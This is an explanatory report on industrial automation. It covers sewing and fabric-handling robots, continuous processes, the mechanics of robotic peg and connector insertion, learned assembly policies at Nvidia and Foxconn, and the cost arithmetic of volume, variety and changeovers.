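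Clothing makers told the team that a seam should be less than 3 mm from its intended line. Without the second camera, the average error was 1.4 mm in ordinary runs, but it rose to 9.8 mm when the researchers weakened the suction to make the cloth slip. With the camera, the average was 1.6 mm in ordinary runs and 3.1 mm with weakened suction. The camera greatly reduced the error caused by slipping, but the average was still slightly over the limit. Each average comes from only ten runs.

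*A Deployment Case Study in Robotic Apparel Automation* (Narayanan, Ajith and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's use of the robot in a factory. They chose denim shorts partly because makers already wash denim after sewing, which removes the stiffener without an extra step. The robot first made back-pocket assemblies, with 90% success in 70 trials at three minutes each. It then sewed the seams that give the shorts their three-dimensional shape, with 90% success in 50 trials at six minutes each. People inspected the results by hand. At these rates, the robot would produce on average one faulty pocket assembly every half hour or one faulty set of seams every hour.

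Humidity caused problems that had not shown up in the laboratory tests. Even within one batch, damp air made the stiffened pieces curl, which disrupted gripping and sewing. The team added more cameras and corrections for the second stage. It estimates that stiffening could help automate about 32% of the operations in making the shorts. The rest would still need other machines or people.

### Robots that handle soft cloth

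Softwear Automation, a company that grew out of the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses cameras to guide ordinary soft cloth through its Sewbot machines. In 2017 it announced a contract to equip 21 production lines at an Arkansas factory owned by Tianyuan Garments, which made over 20 million T-shirts a year for Adidas, according to Robohub. The technology was still unfinished in August 2025, when Softwear Automation raised $20 million. The company spoke of "rapid progress towards commercialization", and Just Style reported that the money would help it complete its T-shirt machine. Ajith and colleagues consider the Sewbots too costly and inflexible for wider use.

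Researchers at the University of Hong Kong wind cut cloth onto rollers, which restores some of the control that machines have over cloth on its original roll. In the alignment system that Dong and colleagues built, a camera locates two flat pieces, and software compares their edges and sewing lines with the design. A suction roller winds up the top piece, carries it over the bottom one and partly unrolls it. After a second camera check, the robot drags the top piece into line and releases it. The system is accurate to within millimetres, but the pieces must start out flat and free of wrinkles so that the software can treat each one as a rigid shape.

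A sewing robot from the same university has to stretch one piece to match a longer one, as when a worker attaches an elastic band to a jacket. Jin, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Straight-line Sewing of Stretchable Fabrics with Different Lengths*, wind the two pieces onto separate rollers, which then unwind at different speeds as the machine sews. Suction through a slit holds the end of each piece on its roller. The force it must supply follows the capstan equation, which also explains why a few turns of rope around a post can hold a ship:

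$$F = F_t\,e^{-\mu\theta}$$

Here $F_t$ is the pull of the stretched cloth, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $\theta$ is the angle in radians over which the cloth touches the roller. If the pull is 5 newtons and $\mu$ is 0.5, the slit must supply only about 0.01 newtons while two full turns remain, but more than 1 newton when half a turn is left. The cloth kept slipping off during the last turn, so Jin and colleagues added a small roller that presses it in place. Once the end of the cloth passes this roller, the robot loses its hold. The robot also needs help at the start, because one end of both pieces must already be under the sewing machine's foot.

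The largest commercial effort in 2026 comes from Aitu, a subsidiary of the Chinese sewing-machine maker Jack Technology. Its robots pick up cut pieces, smooth them and place them in automatic sewing machines. A reporter from the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper, watched one at the fashion company Peacebird in November. The robot put down a thin piece of a shirt cuff, detected that it was slightly out of place and nudged it to the left. Red dots on the cloth helped it find the right spot. The robot works at 50% to 70% of a person's speed, partly because it waits for each piece to be sewn before fetching the next. Peacebird uses the robots only for its simplest class of sewing operations, though these make up more than 70% of the total.

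Aitu's figures for a shirt line at Sunrise Group are more impressive. *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that with seven robots the line needs 12 workers instead of 40 and makes 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. If all 12 people work the full 20 hours, each shirt still takes about 14 minutes of human work, down from 48. Aitu's chief executive told Zhejiang Daily that a robot running around the clock does the work of two or three people, so the seven robots would account for at most 21 of the 28 workers replaced. Automatic cutting and delivery equipment probably replaced the others.

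The robots' reliability depends heavily on the fabric and the task. Aitu reports 97% success in separating plies for one product and one type of fabric, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). In trials on five shirt operations, including collars, cuffs and buttonholes, overall success ranged from 90% to 96%. At Peacebird, a robot takes a minute and a half to sew a jacket cuff. At that pace, if 4% to 10% of attempts failed, a failure would occur every 15 to 38 minutes on average.

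Mesh fabrics, folded edges and three-dimensional seams remain difficult for sewing robots, and a robot trained on shirts may not work on trousers. Technicians still set up the robots, tune them and handle unexpected problems. Even so, Aitu opened a factory in November 2026 to make the robots and already exports them to Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan.

### Glue and knitting

The American company CreateMe joins cloth with adhesive instead of thread. Gluing doesn't require feeding cloth past a needle, so in principle the pieces can stay flat on one surface, but a robot still has to pick them up and align them. Specialty Fabrics Review's *Automated textile manufacturing without sewing* (2026) says the company's T-shirt system needs about 110 square metres of floor. Textile World's *CreateMe, UNTUCKit & Supima® Unite To Launch First Digitally Bonded Garments* (2026) reports plans for about 50,000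 bonded T-shirts a year from the third quarter of 2026. That is about 137 a day, or a seventh of the output of Aitu's shirt line.

Knitting can avoid loose pieces altogether. Dezeen's *OpenKnit is an open source 3D-knitting machine that creates garments* describes a machine whose carriage pulls yarn across a row of hooked needles. The needles rise to catch the yarn and draw it down into loops. The carriage can also move loops from one needle to another to shape the garment and close it into a tube. The needles hold the working loops throughout, so nobody has to find an edge or align two pieces. OpenKnit takes about an hour per garment, while commercial machines take minutes, according to Bloomberg's *This machine can make your sweater from scratch*.

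Whole-garment knitting is therefore the most complete automation of clothes-making so far, but it can't replace all sewing because it produces only jumpers and other knitwear, while crisp shirts and jeans need woven cloth. Other ways of making garments in one piece are at an early stage. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *MIT robot weaves strange clothes like a spider—from plastic* that an MIT robot that weaves clothes from plastic made a custom-fit glove in 15 minutes.

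### Liquids, powders and hot steel

Although a liquid has no shape of its own, refineries and chemical plants are among the most automated factories. They often run for years between planned shutdowns, with small crews who watch the controls, take samples and make repairs. Because pipes confine the liquid, the plant only has to control quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature, and no machine has to pick up separate items or turn them the right way round.

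Powders flow less reliably. Their grains can wedge together into an arch above a hopper's outlet and block the flow, and damp powder sticks to the walls. A plant may need vibrators or air jets to keep the powder moving, and sometimes a worker has to loosen it by hitting the hopper with a hammer.

In continuous casting, molten steel flows into a water-cooled mould, where its surface hardens into a shell. Rollers draw the steel out as a continuous bar, and a torch cuts it into lengths called billets. Machines can still control the steel after cutting because each billet is rigid and keeps its shape without the rollers. When cloth is cut, the pieces lose the tension that held them and have no stiffness to keep them in shape.

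The rule that automation suits rigid parts is therefore too narrow. Something must constrain the material while a machine works on it, but tension, a suction table or a pipe can do this as well as stiffness can. Rigidity is especially convenient because a rigid part keeps its shape as it moves between machines, whereas cloth needs a new constraint at each one.

A continuous process can need very few people, as at the wire-rod mill in Donawitz, Austria, which heats steel billets and squeezes them through a long series of rollers into thin rod. The mill's owner, voestalpine (2017), describes it as fully automated, with a capacity of 550,000 tonnes a year and an investment of €140 million. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that the mill needed just 14 employees. If that number covers all shifts, only three or four people would be at work at any time. The number probably excludes many people who support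 the mill. voestalpine also mentions satellite navigation for its forklifts, which suggests that people still move some of the coils of rod by forklift.

The steel speeds up as the rollers make it thinner. If a billet 150 mm square becomes round rod 5.5 mm across, each metre of billet makes about 950 metres of rod, so the rod must leave the last rollers about 950 times as fast as the billet enters the first. A billet entering at 10 cm a second would come out as rod at about 95 metres a second. If one set of rollers near the end ran 0.1% too slowly for the set before it, almost 10 cm of slack would build up between them every second.

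Even in this process, each billet has a new front end that must enter every set of rollers. If it misses one, hot rod piles up on the mill floor until somebody clears it. An upgrade due by early 2027 will let the mill take billets 180 mm square, according to SteelOrbis' *Voestalpine subsidiary commissions Danieli for wire rod mill upgrade* (2025). These hold 44% more steel than the current ones for the same length, so the mill would thread about 30% fewer front ends per tonne.

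## Contact and dexterity: fitting parts together by robot

A placement machine can set a chip on a circuit board to within 0.03 mm, but it could not push a memory module into a slot on the same board. The chip only has to land in soft solder paste, whereas the slot pushes back. Fitting parts together takes dexterity when the job makes one or more of these demands:

- **Small clearances:** the parts leave less room than the robot's likely error in position.
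- **Forces to feel:** the right next movement depends on how hard the parts press on each other, and where.
- **Blocked views:** the gripper or the part hides the place where the two parts meet.
- **Several parts at once:** one hand has to hold a cable aside, for example, while the other pushes in a connector.

Positioning a part precisely is a different ability from fitting it into another part. Nobody can hold a hand still to within 0.03 mm, yet most people can put a key in a lock in the dark because they adjust to what they feel. The industrial arm in *ContactDP* (2026) returns to the same point to within 0.03 mm, but the researchers still gave it a force sensor at the wrist and a touch sensor at the gripper for plugging in tight connectors. The arm may be exactly where its program puts it while the socket is slightly off or the connector has slipped in the gripper. The parts then touch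 in the wrong place, and the forces between them determine what happens next.

### How a peg enters a hole

Engineers study this problem with a round peg and a round hole. If the hole has diameter $D$ and the peg has diameter $d$, the clearance ratio is

$$c = \frac{D - d}{D}$$

A 10 mm hole with a peg 0.02 mm thinner has a clearance ratio of 0.002. Whitney (2004), in *rigid part mating*, another of the MIT lectures, divides the insertion into three stages:

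1. **Chamfer crossing.** The tip lands on the chamfer, a sloping rim around the hole, and slides down it into the opening. Without a chamfer, this peg would have to arrive within 0.01 mm of the hole's centre. A chamfer 1 mm wide increases the allowance to about 1 mm.
2. **One-point contact.** The tip is inside the hole, and the peg rubs against it in one place.
3. **Two-point contact.** A tilted peg soon touches the opposite side as well. From then on, the hole limits how far the peg can tilt.

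For a small tilt $\theta$, in radians, the second contact begins at a depth $l$ given by

$$l = \frac{cD}{\theta}$$

The deeper the peg goes, the less it can tilt. At a depth of 5 mm, the peg in the example can tilt by at most 0.004 radians, or about a quarter of a degree.

A peg can get stuck in two ways during two-point contact. One is wedging, in which the walls squeeze the peg so that it stays stuck even after the robot lets go. Friction with coefficient $\mu$ lets the force at each contact tilt by up to $\arctan\mu$ from straight across the hole. If the two contacts are almost level with each other, their forces can point directly at each other and hold the peg between them. The contacts are a distance $l$ apart along the hole and about $D$ apart across it, so wedging is possible when $l/D$ is less than $\mu$.

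To avoid wedging, the peg must therefore be deeper than $\mu D$ when it first touches both sides. Putting the depth formula into this condition gives Whitney's limit on the tilt:

$$\theta < \frac{c}{\mu}$$

With $c$ = 0.002 and $\mu$ = 0.3, the limit is 0.0067 radians, or about 0.4 degrees. A peg tilted by 0.2 degrees touches both sides at a depth of 5.7 mm, which is beyond the 3 mm at which wedging stops being possible. A peg tilted by 0.5 degrees touches both sides at 2.3 mm and may wedge.

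The other failure is jamming, which comes from pushing in the wrong direction or off centre. Suppose the robot pushes with a force $F$ along a line that lies a distance $e$ to one side of the peg's axis. The push tries to turn the peg, and each wall resists with a force of $Fe/l$. Friction at the two contacts then adds up to $2\mu Fe/l$. If this is more than $F$, the peg stops. It therefore jams when

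$$e > \frac{l}{2\mu}$$

A peg inserted to a depth of 3 mm jams if the push is more than 5 mm off centre, but at 15 mm the push can be up to 25 mm off centre without jamming it. Pushing harder on a jammed peg doesn't help, because friction rises in proportion, but pushing in a better direction frees it. A wedged peg usually has to come out so that the robot can start again.

### Compliance at the tip of the peg

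Compliance is controlled give in a tool or gripper that lets parts align as they touch. Without it, even a good chamfer is of little use. On a chamfer at 45 degrees with $\mu$ = 0.3, each newton of downward push produces about 0.54 newtons sideways. If the gripper gives way by 1 mm for every 10 newtons of sideways force, a downward push of 19 newtons moves the peg 1 mm towards the hole. If the gripper is 50 times stiffer, the same movement takes about 930 newtons, roughly the weight of a 95 kg person, and something will probably break first. The shape of the chamfer also matters, and Whitney, Gustavson and Hennessey (1983), in *Designing Chamfers*, derived straight and curved shapes from limits on the insertion force and tested the theory by experiment.

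The location of the give matters as much as the amount. An ordinary gripper bends somewhere above the peg, so a sideways force at the tip turns the peg as well as moving it. The compliance centre is the point at which a sideways force moves the peg without turning it. Let $L$ be the distance from this point to the tip, $K_x$ the gripper's stiffness against sideways movement and $K_\theta$ its stiffness against turning. If the chamfer moves the tip sideways by $\varepsilon$, the peg turns by

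$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\varepsilon L}{L^2 + K_\theta/K_x}$$

With $L$ = 100 mm, $K_\theta/K_x$ = 10,000 mm² and $\varepsilon$ = 1 mm, the extra tilt is 0.005 radians, or 0.29 degrees. A peg that arrived tilted 0.2 degrees in the same direction is now at 0.49 degrees, which is over the limit. If the compliance centre is at the tip, $L$ is zero and the chamfer adds no tilt, so the limit of $c/\mu$ applies to the peg's initial tilt alone.

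A remote-centre compliance is a device from the 1970s that fits between the robot's wrist and its gripper. It puts the centre of compliance near the tip of the peg, some distance from the device itself, hence "remote". A common design uses rubber pads set at an angle, so that lines through them meet near the end of the peg. A sideways force at the tip shifts the peg without turning it, and a twisting force turns it about its tip. The device has no sensors, motors or software. Whitney contrasts it with a robot that measures forces and calculates its response, a method the lecture calls costly and slow.

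Such a device lowers the sideways forces and torques that cause jamming. It can't straighten a peg that arrives crooked, so the gripper and fixture still have to hold the parts at nearly the right angle. The centre is also at a fixed distance, so a much longer peg needs a different device.

Many connectors are harder to fit than a peg because they go in only one way round, have many pins and often have to latch. Schimmels and Peshkin, in *Admittance Matrix Design for Force Guided Assembly*, call parts "force-assemblable" if the contact force at every possible misalignment is enough to determine a movement that reduces the error. A peg on a chamfer meets this condition because the slope pushes it towards the hole. A connector that lands on the flat face of a socket may not, because the face pushes straight back whichever side the opening is on.

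A robot that misses an opening can search for it by touch. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026), an arm plugs the six connectors of a small harness into a test board. A camera lines up each connector with its socket, and a force sensor detects whether the connector has gone in. If not, the arm moves it in a spiral while monitoring the force until it finds the opening. This search works here because other equipment, or a person, has already done most of the positioning. Each connector has to start within 5 cm of its socket, with its cable hanging within 45 degrees of vertical.

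### Robots on the GB300 server

The GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet-sized AI server that connects 72 Nvidia processors. In October 2026, Nvidia and its manufacturing partner Hon Hai, also known as Foxconn, said that robots had improved success rates on critical steps of the server's assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates* (2026). The work focused on test trays, which Nvidia uses to check its computing systems before they go to customers, according to Nvidia's account as reported in Avdeev's *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026) ("the machines that make machines") on the Russian site ServerNews.

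One job is to install the busbar, a metal bar that carries power across the tray. Robots pick it up, carry it into place and fasten it with screws at 16 points. They succeed more than 95% of the time and take 160 seconds. Nvidia's targets are 99.5% and 124 seconds. With a 95% success rate and 160 seconds per installation, one would fail about every 53 minutes of continuous work, compared with about every seven hours at the targets.

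The target is hard to reach because there are so many steps. Even if the robot succeeded with each of the 16 screws 99.7% of the time and nothing else went wrong, only 95% of busbars would be free of failures.

The other job is to plug in two large and two small connectors, each with a cable attached. The robots succeed 90% to 95% of the time and take 40 seconds per cable. That is 160 seconds for all four, more than twice the target of 72 seconds. If the success rate applies to single cables, the robots plug in all four on only 66% to 81% of trays.

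Avdeev gives no success rate from before the change, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Nvidia considers the system not ready for mass use, partly because the robots have trouble coordinating while they plug in connectors. So people probably still assemble most of the trays, or at least finish the ones the robots fail to complete. Nvidia wants adaptable robots for this work because it needs relatively few test trays and their design changes quickly.

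### Teaching a robot to insert a busbar

Two Nvidia researchers have published a training method for a very similar task. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, taught a robot arm to insert a busbar into a data-centre tray, and to insert the fixture that has to go in first. Both tasks come from an existing production process, although the researchers don't name the product. They also tested a memory module and a simple peg. Training takes four steps:

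1. The researchers train software to recognise a successful insertion.
2. An operator guides the arm through the task 20 times.
3. The arm practises by reinforcement learning and receives a reward for each success. When it goes wrong, the operator holds down a button, which pauses the software, and moves the arm by hand. These corrections become training data.
4. The arm makes 100 attempts without help, each from a random starting position.

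Training produces a policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements. This one receives images from two cameras on the wrist, along with the arm's position and speed, but no force measurements.

Compared with an earlier training method, the new one raised the arm's success rate at inserting the busbar from 85% to 99% and cut the time from 3.9 to 2.0 seconds. The operator also made 86% fewer corrections during training. For the memory module, the success rate rose from 88% to 98%, averaged over five training runs.

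The main cause was a better controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor torques. To test it separately, the researchers kept the earlier method's 3D mouse, a small handle for steering the arm, and replaced only the controller. Busbar success was then 98% at 2.1 seconds. Guiding the arm by hand reduced the operator's work but hardly affected the final result.

The new controller makes the arm behave like a well-damped spring and updates the torques 1,000 times a second. The arm's compliance comes from this software instead of rubber pads. When the researchers drove the arm into a hard surface, the force peaked at 22.5 newtons, compared with 46.5 for a simpler type of controller common in robot learning.

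The busbar result comes from one training run with one operator, and 99 successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%. Each attempt began with the arm already holding the part. The two seconds cover only the insertion, while the 160 seconds for the GB300 tray include fetching the busbar and driving the screws. If the insertion failed 1% of the time and happened once every 160 seconds, it would cause a failure about every four and a half hours. On these figures, most failures in the full job come from something other than the insertion.

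Foxconn seems to have got further with Nvidia's next server, Vera Rubin. Nvidia's Dion Harris said in a speech at Foxconn's own technology event that Foxconn had fully automated assembly of the server's computing tray, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). Nvidia had made that tray completely modular, so the robots may have an easier job than on the GB300. The report gives no failure rate or count of the people who load and maintain the line.

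### Learned policies outside the laboratory

Neuromeka's motor line, where a robot inserts and solders power cables, is still the best-documented case of a learned policy working in a factory. Kim and colleagues used learning only to grip the motor, insert the cables and guide the soldering iron, and used fixed programs for the rest. Each learned task needed less than 20 minutes of recorded examples, but developing the system and fitting it into the line took more than a year.

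The team also compared its controllers with other methods on the same hardware, running 150 trials per task. The team's controllers succeeded more than 99% of the time. A large general-purpose robot model, which the team had trained further on the same examples, did worse than conventional programming at cable insertion and often gripped the motor the wrong way round. Kim and colleagues attribute their advantage to simplifying the policy's visual input. Their software first finds the three holes in the circuit board, then gives the policy a close-up of the correct one so that cables already in place don't interfere.

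Robots can do some of their practice in simulation. In *Simulation-based Learning of Electrical Cabinet Assembly Using Robot Skills* (2026), a robot learned in simulation to mount electrical terminals on a metal rail and then carried out 1,034 real assemblies. The researchers moved the rail by up to 5 mm and turned it by up to 8 degrees either way. Success rates reached 100% over most of this range and dropped mainly at the largest angles. A factory using such a robot could use a much less precise fixture.

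An Nvidia project called ENPIRE uses AI even for the programming. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes how AI coding agents write control code, test it on real arms, study the camera footage and the errors, and keep the versions that work. In one demonstration, an arm picks up a graphics card, passes it to a second arm and seats it in its slot.

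ENPIRE's success rate is 99%, but this allows up to eight attempts at each subtask, according to TweakTown. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 44% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 99% within eight attempts. An unattended line can use a robot that needs several tries, provided that the line can wait and failed tries don't damage anything, since a damaged slot on an expensive circuit board would cost far more than the lost time.

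The table shows how often some of these robots would fail if they ran continuously. The last column is the time per attempt divided by the failure rate.

| Task | Success rate | Time per attempt | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busbar, insertion only (laboratory) | 99% | 2 s | 3.4 minutes |
| Memory module (laboratory) | 98% | 4 s | 3.3 minutes |
| GB300 busbar with 16 screws | Over 95% | 160 s | Over 53 minutes |
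| GB300 connector | 90–95% | 40 s | 7–13 minutes |
| Motor cable, inserted and soldered (factory) | 99.4% | 53 s | About 2.5 hours |
| Humanoid moving parts in Nanchang (factory) | 98.5% | 18 s | 20 minutes |

Each of these robots would probably fail at least once in an eight-hour shift. The time between interventions could be longer than the times in the last column if the robot recovers by itself, or shorter if people have to load the cell, as at Neuromeka.

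### Humanoids at Foxconn

In 2025, Foxconn and Nvidia were discussing humanoid robots for a new GB300 factory in Houston, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots for the first time*. Humanoids have since reached Foxconn's factories, although the ones Nvidia describes in an article about Taiwanese manufacturers have wheels instead of legs. They pick and place parts, use two arms together and drive screws with controlled force.

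Avdeev, however, describes specialised robots for the GB300 test trays. Foxconn gave more attention to industrial and medical robots than to two-legged ones at its technology event in late October 2026, according to *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype* (Liao, 2026). Legs can help a robot reach a bench but do not help it plug in a connector there, and wheels are usually enough for moving around a flat factory floor.

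The humanoids with the best published success rates, at the battery maker CATL and on AGIBOT's electronics line, also work at fixed stations, so their results are evidence about arms, grippers and software more than about the human shape. A humanoid's main advantage in a factory is that it can use a workplace built for people without much rebuilding. For delicate assembly, it needs good hands, as any other robot does.

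### Do robots need a human sense of touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, doubts that today's humanoids will learn human dexterity. He points first to how much people rely on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors. When a person's fingertips are numb, small jobs such as lighting a match become slow and clumsy, even though their eyes and muscles work normally.

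Robots increasingly learn from videos of people or from recordings of people operating robots. These show how the hands move but contain little of what a person's fingertips feel. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion between Cotra and Lee, summarises Brooks as arguing that engineers don't have sensors that could record what fingertips feel. If so, more videos won't solve the problem, because they all lack the information that guides the movement. Lee likewise thinks that current robot hands are far behind human ones. He points out that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

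One reply is that robots can use other sensors. Collier compares them to self-driving cars, which have lidar and radar as well as cameras because the cameras can't do everything a human eye does. A factory can also put sensors in places where people have none. For example, the load sensor under Neuromeka's motors detects stuck cables that the cameras can't reliably see. An electric screwdriver can measure its own torque, so a robot at CATL or Foxconn doesn't need to feel a screw as a person does to get it tight.

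Cotra accepts that weak thumbs or poor touch sensing may hold robots back, but she thinks their control, or "brains", limits them more. A simple test for a particular task is to have a skilled person operate the robot without touch feedback. If the person succeeds, the hardware is good enough for that task, and the robot lacks only the skill to use it.

Johannsmeier and Narang's experiments come close to this test. Their operator, using a 3D mouse, could see the arm but could not feel the busbar touching the tray. The operator still completed 20 insertions in 221 seconds with the old controller, or 11 seconds each. The trained policy later inserted the busbar in two to four seconds, also without force measurements. The arm didn't need human-like touch for this task, and changing only the controller raised success from 85% to 98%. This is good evidence for Cotra's view, at least for stiff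 parts that the robot already holds firmly.

The results are much less informative about the skills that Brooks has in mind. The arm never had to pick up the busbar, change its grip or turn a part between its fingers, the movements for which people rely most on their fingertips. Both of Neuromeka's failures happened because the software wrongly classified a cable as fully inserted. A worker might have felt that the cable was loose, but a sensor could probably catch the same error if the robot gave the cable a small tug, as terminal-insertion machines already do. The failures are therefore only weak evidence that robots need sensitive skin.

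The touch sensor at the gripper in *ContactDP* is a commercial product, but a soft sensing surface that rubs against metal all day will wear out. Lee mentions that a cut finger heals, which no robot finger does. Replacing a worn fingertip is a minor expense in a staffed factory, but in a factory without people, a robot would have to make that repair too.

A harder test would use small, loose parts. For example, operators could separate one washer from a handful and then start a nut on a thread hidden by the hand. If skilled operators can't do this through a robot that gives them only camera images, better control software alone is unlikely to succeed either. If they can, Brooks's argument is much weaker for factory work.

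## Volume, variety and changeovers

Nvidia's GB300 test trays are few, and their design changes often. These are separate difficulties, but people who write about automation usually treat them as one. Fraunhofer IPT's *AI-Powered Robotics in Industrial Production*, for example, says that companies design today's automation mainly for high-volume series production and that it reaches its limits when products vary a lot.

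Total volume is the number of units a factory makes over the product's lifetime. Variety is the number of different versions of the product. Lot size is the number of identical units made between changeovers, and it determines how often the line has to switch versions.

Suppose a factory makes 120,000 brackets a year in 12 designs. It needs 12 programs and perhaps 12 fixtures. If it runs each design for a month, it changes over only 12 times a year. If it makes the same brackets in lots of 100, it changes over 1,200 times. The gear plant with the tub-fed lathes makes 12 models but changes over only every three shifts, according to Cutting Tool Engineering. At about two minutes a gear, each lot is roughly 720 gears.

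### How many units pay for the machine

A factory that automates a product pays a fixed cost $F$ for robots, fixtures, programming and installation, then saves an amount $s$ on every unit it no longer makes by hand. It recovers its money at the break-even volume:

$$V = \frac{F}{s}$$

If automation costs $600,000 and saves 50 cents a unit, the break-even volume is 1.2 million units. At 300,000 units a year, the firm takes four years to break even. If it drops the product after three, it loses money even if the machine works perfectly.

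Tooling costs per unit also fall as volume rises. *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation* (2019) estimates what contract manufacturers would charge to build an inexpensive robot arm called Blue. Tooling and other one-off expenses come to $172,000. They add $17,200 to each arm in a run of ten, or about three quarters of the manufactured cost, but about $114 in a run of 1,500, or less than 5%.

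Engineering is part of the fixed cost of automation, and AI may make it much cheaper. If engineering is half of the $600,000 and AI cuts that half by 90%, the fixed cost falls to $330,000 and the break-even volume to 660,000 units. Even if engineering were free, the break-even volume would fall only to 600,000, because the firm would still have to buy the hardware.

Half is a plausible but rough estimate of engineering's share of the investment. In an interview for *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020), one company said that integration, the work of turning a robot into a working production cell, costs four to five times as much as the robot. A conference paper in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) puts the robot at a quarter of the total investment. The rest includes grippers and sensors as well as engineers' time, so neither figure isolates engineering.

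The evidence for a 90% cut is weaker. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) describes AI agents that write programs for the industrial computers that control machines. In internal projects at the robot maker KUKA and its parent company Midea, the agents reportedly reduced development time by 45% on average. But this programming takes only about one person-month in a typical custom project. If that month costs $15,000, a 45% reduction saves less than $7,000, or about 1% of the $600,000.

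*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) found that four robot programmers at a small German firm were no more productive with an AI agent, except on highly repetitive code. The firm's data had to stay on its own server, so the programmers used a downloadable open-weight model on a single graphics processor. Their results improved between the two test days, eight weeks apart. Stronger models would probably do better, but the programmers also missed the visual feedback they normally get from simulation. In *What High-Mix, Low-Volume Automation Really Requires* (Begg, 2026), FANUC's Jerry Perez similarly says that collaborative robots make automation easier to start but don't remove the engineering decisions that determine whether it succeeds.

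Cheaper engineering could help factories automate varied products more than high-volume ones. Suppose a factory already has a suitable robot cell that saves 50 cents a unit, and each new version of the product needs $20,000 of design, programming and testing but no new hardware. The factory must make 40,000 units of a new version to recover that cost. If AI cuts the cost by 90%, the break-even volume also falls by 90%, to 4,000 units, because there is no new hardware to pay for.

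Firms can spread the cost of equipment over several products only if they reuse it, which they often fail to do. One company in *The State of Industrial Robotics* said that when it closed a line, throwing away all the robots was often cheaper than reusing them. Each product then has to cover the full cost of its robots.

High system cost still holds back advanced robots, according to *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026). Customers can rent instead of buying. The supplier Workr told Robotics & Automation News (2026) that it charges $25 an hour with no upfront payment. The customer's break-even volume is then close to zero if the robot is fast enough. To compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour, it must work at least 83% as fast.

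Robots with learned assembly skills can be much slower than that. *Models Matter* (2026) estimates that one arm working for 24 hours does about 75% of what a person does in eight, which is a quarter of a person's speed. The system costs about $60,000 without custom integration. It would save six hours of work a day, or $180 at the same wage, and pay for itself in about 11 months of continuous running. There would be no saving if somebody had to stay beside it all night, so a slow robot is worth buying partly because it can run unattended for long periods.

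### People, robots and dedicated machines

Boothroyd's *Design for Assembly* (1987) compares three ways of assembling a small 24-part product: three sheet-metal pieces, a spindle and 20 fasteners (screws, nuts and washers). The table combines the estimated costs with HKUST's description of each method.

| Method | Equipment | Assembly cost per unit | Changing to another product |
|---|---|---|---|
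| Manual | Benches, bins and simple jigs | 98 cents at almost any volume | Cheap and quick |
| Robotic | Robots with part feeders | About 38 cents at 200,000 a year | Possible with much of the same equipment |
| Dedicated high-speed | A machine built for one product | About 14 cents at 2.4 million a year | Slow and expensive, with new fixtures or machines |

The manual cost per unit hardly depends on volume because the equipment is cheap and every unit takes a worker about the same time. The high-speed machine needs high volume to keep it busy. On two eight-hour shifts, 250 days a year, making 2.4 million units a year means one every six seconds. If the same machine made only 200,000 a year, it would stand idle for more than 90% of those shifts. If three quarters of the 14 cents pays for the machine, each unit would cost about $1.30 to assemble at that lower volume, more than by hand.

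At 200,000 units a year, a robot cell has 72 seconds for each unit, so one arm can add many of the parts in turn. The cell needs fewer workheads than the high-speed machine, and they are in use more of the time.

These are estimates from a costing method, in 1987 dollars, and Boothroyd chose volumes that show each kind of machine at its best. HKUST gives broader limits, with manual assembly below about 1,000 units a year, high-speed machines above a million and robots in between. The lower limit can't apply to Boothroyd's product, because saving 60 cents on each of 1,000 units would be worth $600 a year, far too little to pay for a robot. A robot can pay for itself at such volumes only if each unit takes a lot of labour. Boothroyd estimates that automating assembly of a two-part version of the product would save only about 4 cents a unit.

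### Time lost to changeovers

Even if a factory has enough total volume to pay for a machine, it may lose much of the machine's time to switching between products. With a changeover time $S$, lot size $Q$ and cycle time $t$, the machine works for $Qt$ and then stands still for $S$. The fraction of time lost is

$$L = \frac{S}{S + Qt}$$

If a changeover takes 30 minutes and each piece takes five minutes to make, changeovers take up 23% of the machine's time with batches of 20 and 3% with batches of 200.

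A changeover of a given length takes up a larger share of a fast machine's time because the machine finishes each lot sooner. Automation World's *Why High-Mix, Low-Volume Manufacturers are Adopting Flexible Automation* (2022) describes a frozen-pizza packing line that needed 30 minutes to switch between boxes and shrink-wrap. A new machine switches in five minutes, handles 41 versions of the product and packs up to 27 cases a minute. At top speed, it packs a lot of 1,000 cases in 37 minutes. A 30-minute changeover would take up 45% of the combined packing and changeover time, compared with 12% for a five-minute one.

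The new machine carries products on movers that run independently around a track. On similar equipment, two movers can hold a bag by its opposite ends, and software adjusts the gap between them for each bag size, so nobody has to unbolt and move a guide.

A shop can also prepare the next job while the machine is running the current one. At MacKay Manufacturing in Spokane, Washington, operators load the new tools and fixture during production (Hanson, 2012, *Horizontal Autopilot*). The whole setup takes less than ten minutes, and the machine is stopped for only part of that time.

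### Changeovers and the unattended run

Short changeovers save machine time, but they don't necessarily let anyone go home. If a person has to do each changeover, the machine can run alone only until it finishes the lot:

$$T \le Qt$$

When a person has to do each changeover, a machine can run unattended for only one lot. With a five-minute cycle, that is 100 minutes for a lot of 20 and nearly 17 hours for a lot of 200. Cutting the changeover from 30 minutes to 30 seconds reduces the time lost with lots of 20 from 23% to 0.5%, but somebody still has to come every 100 minutes. If the changeover is automatic but still takes 30 minutes, the machine loses 23% of its time but can run all night.

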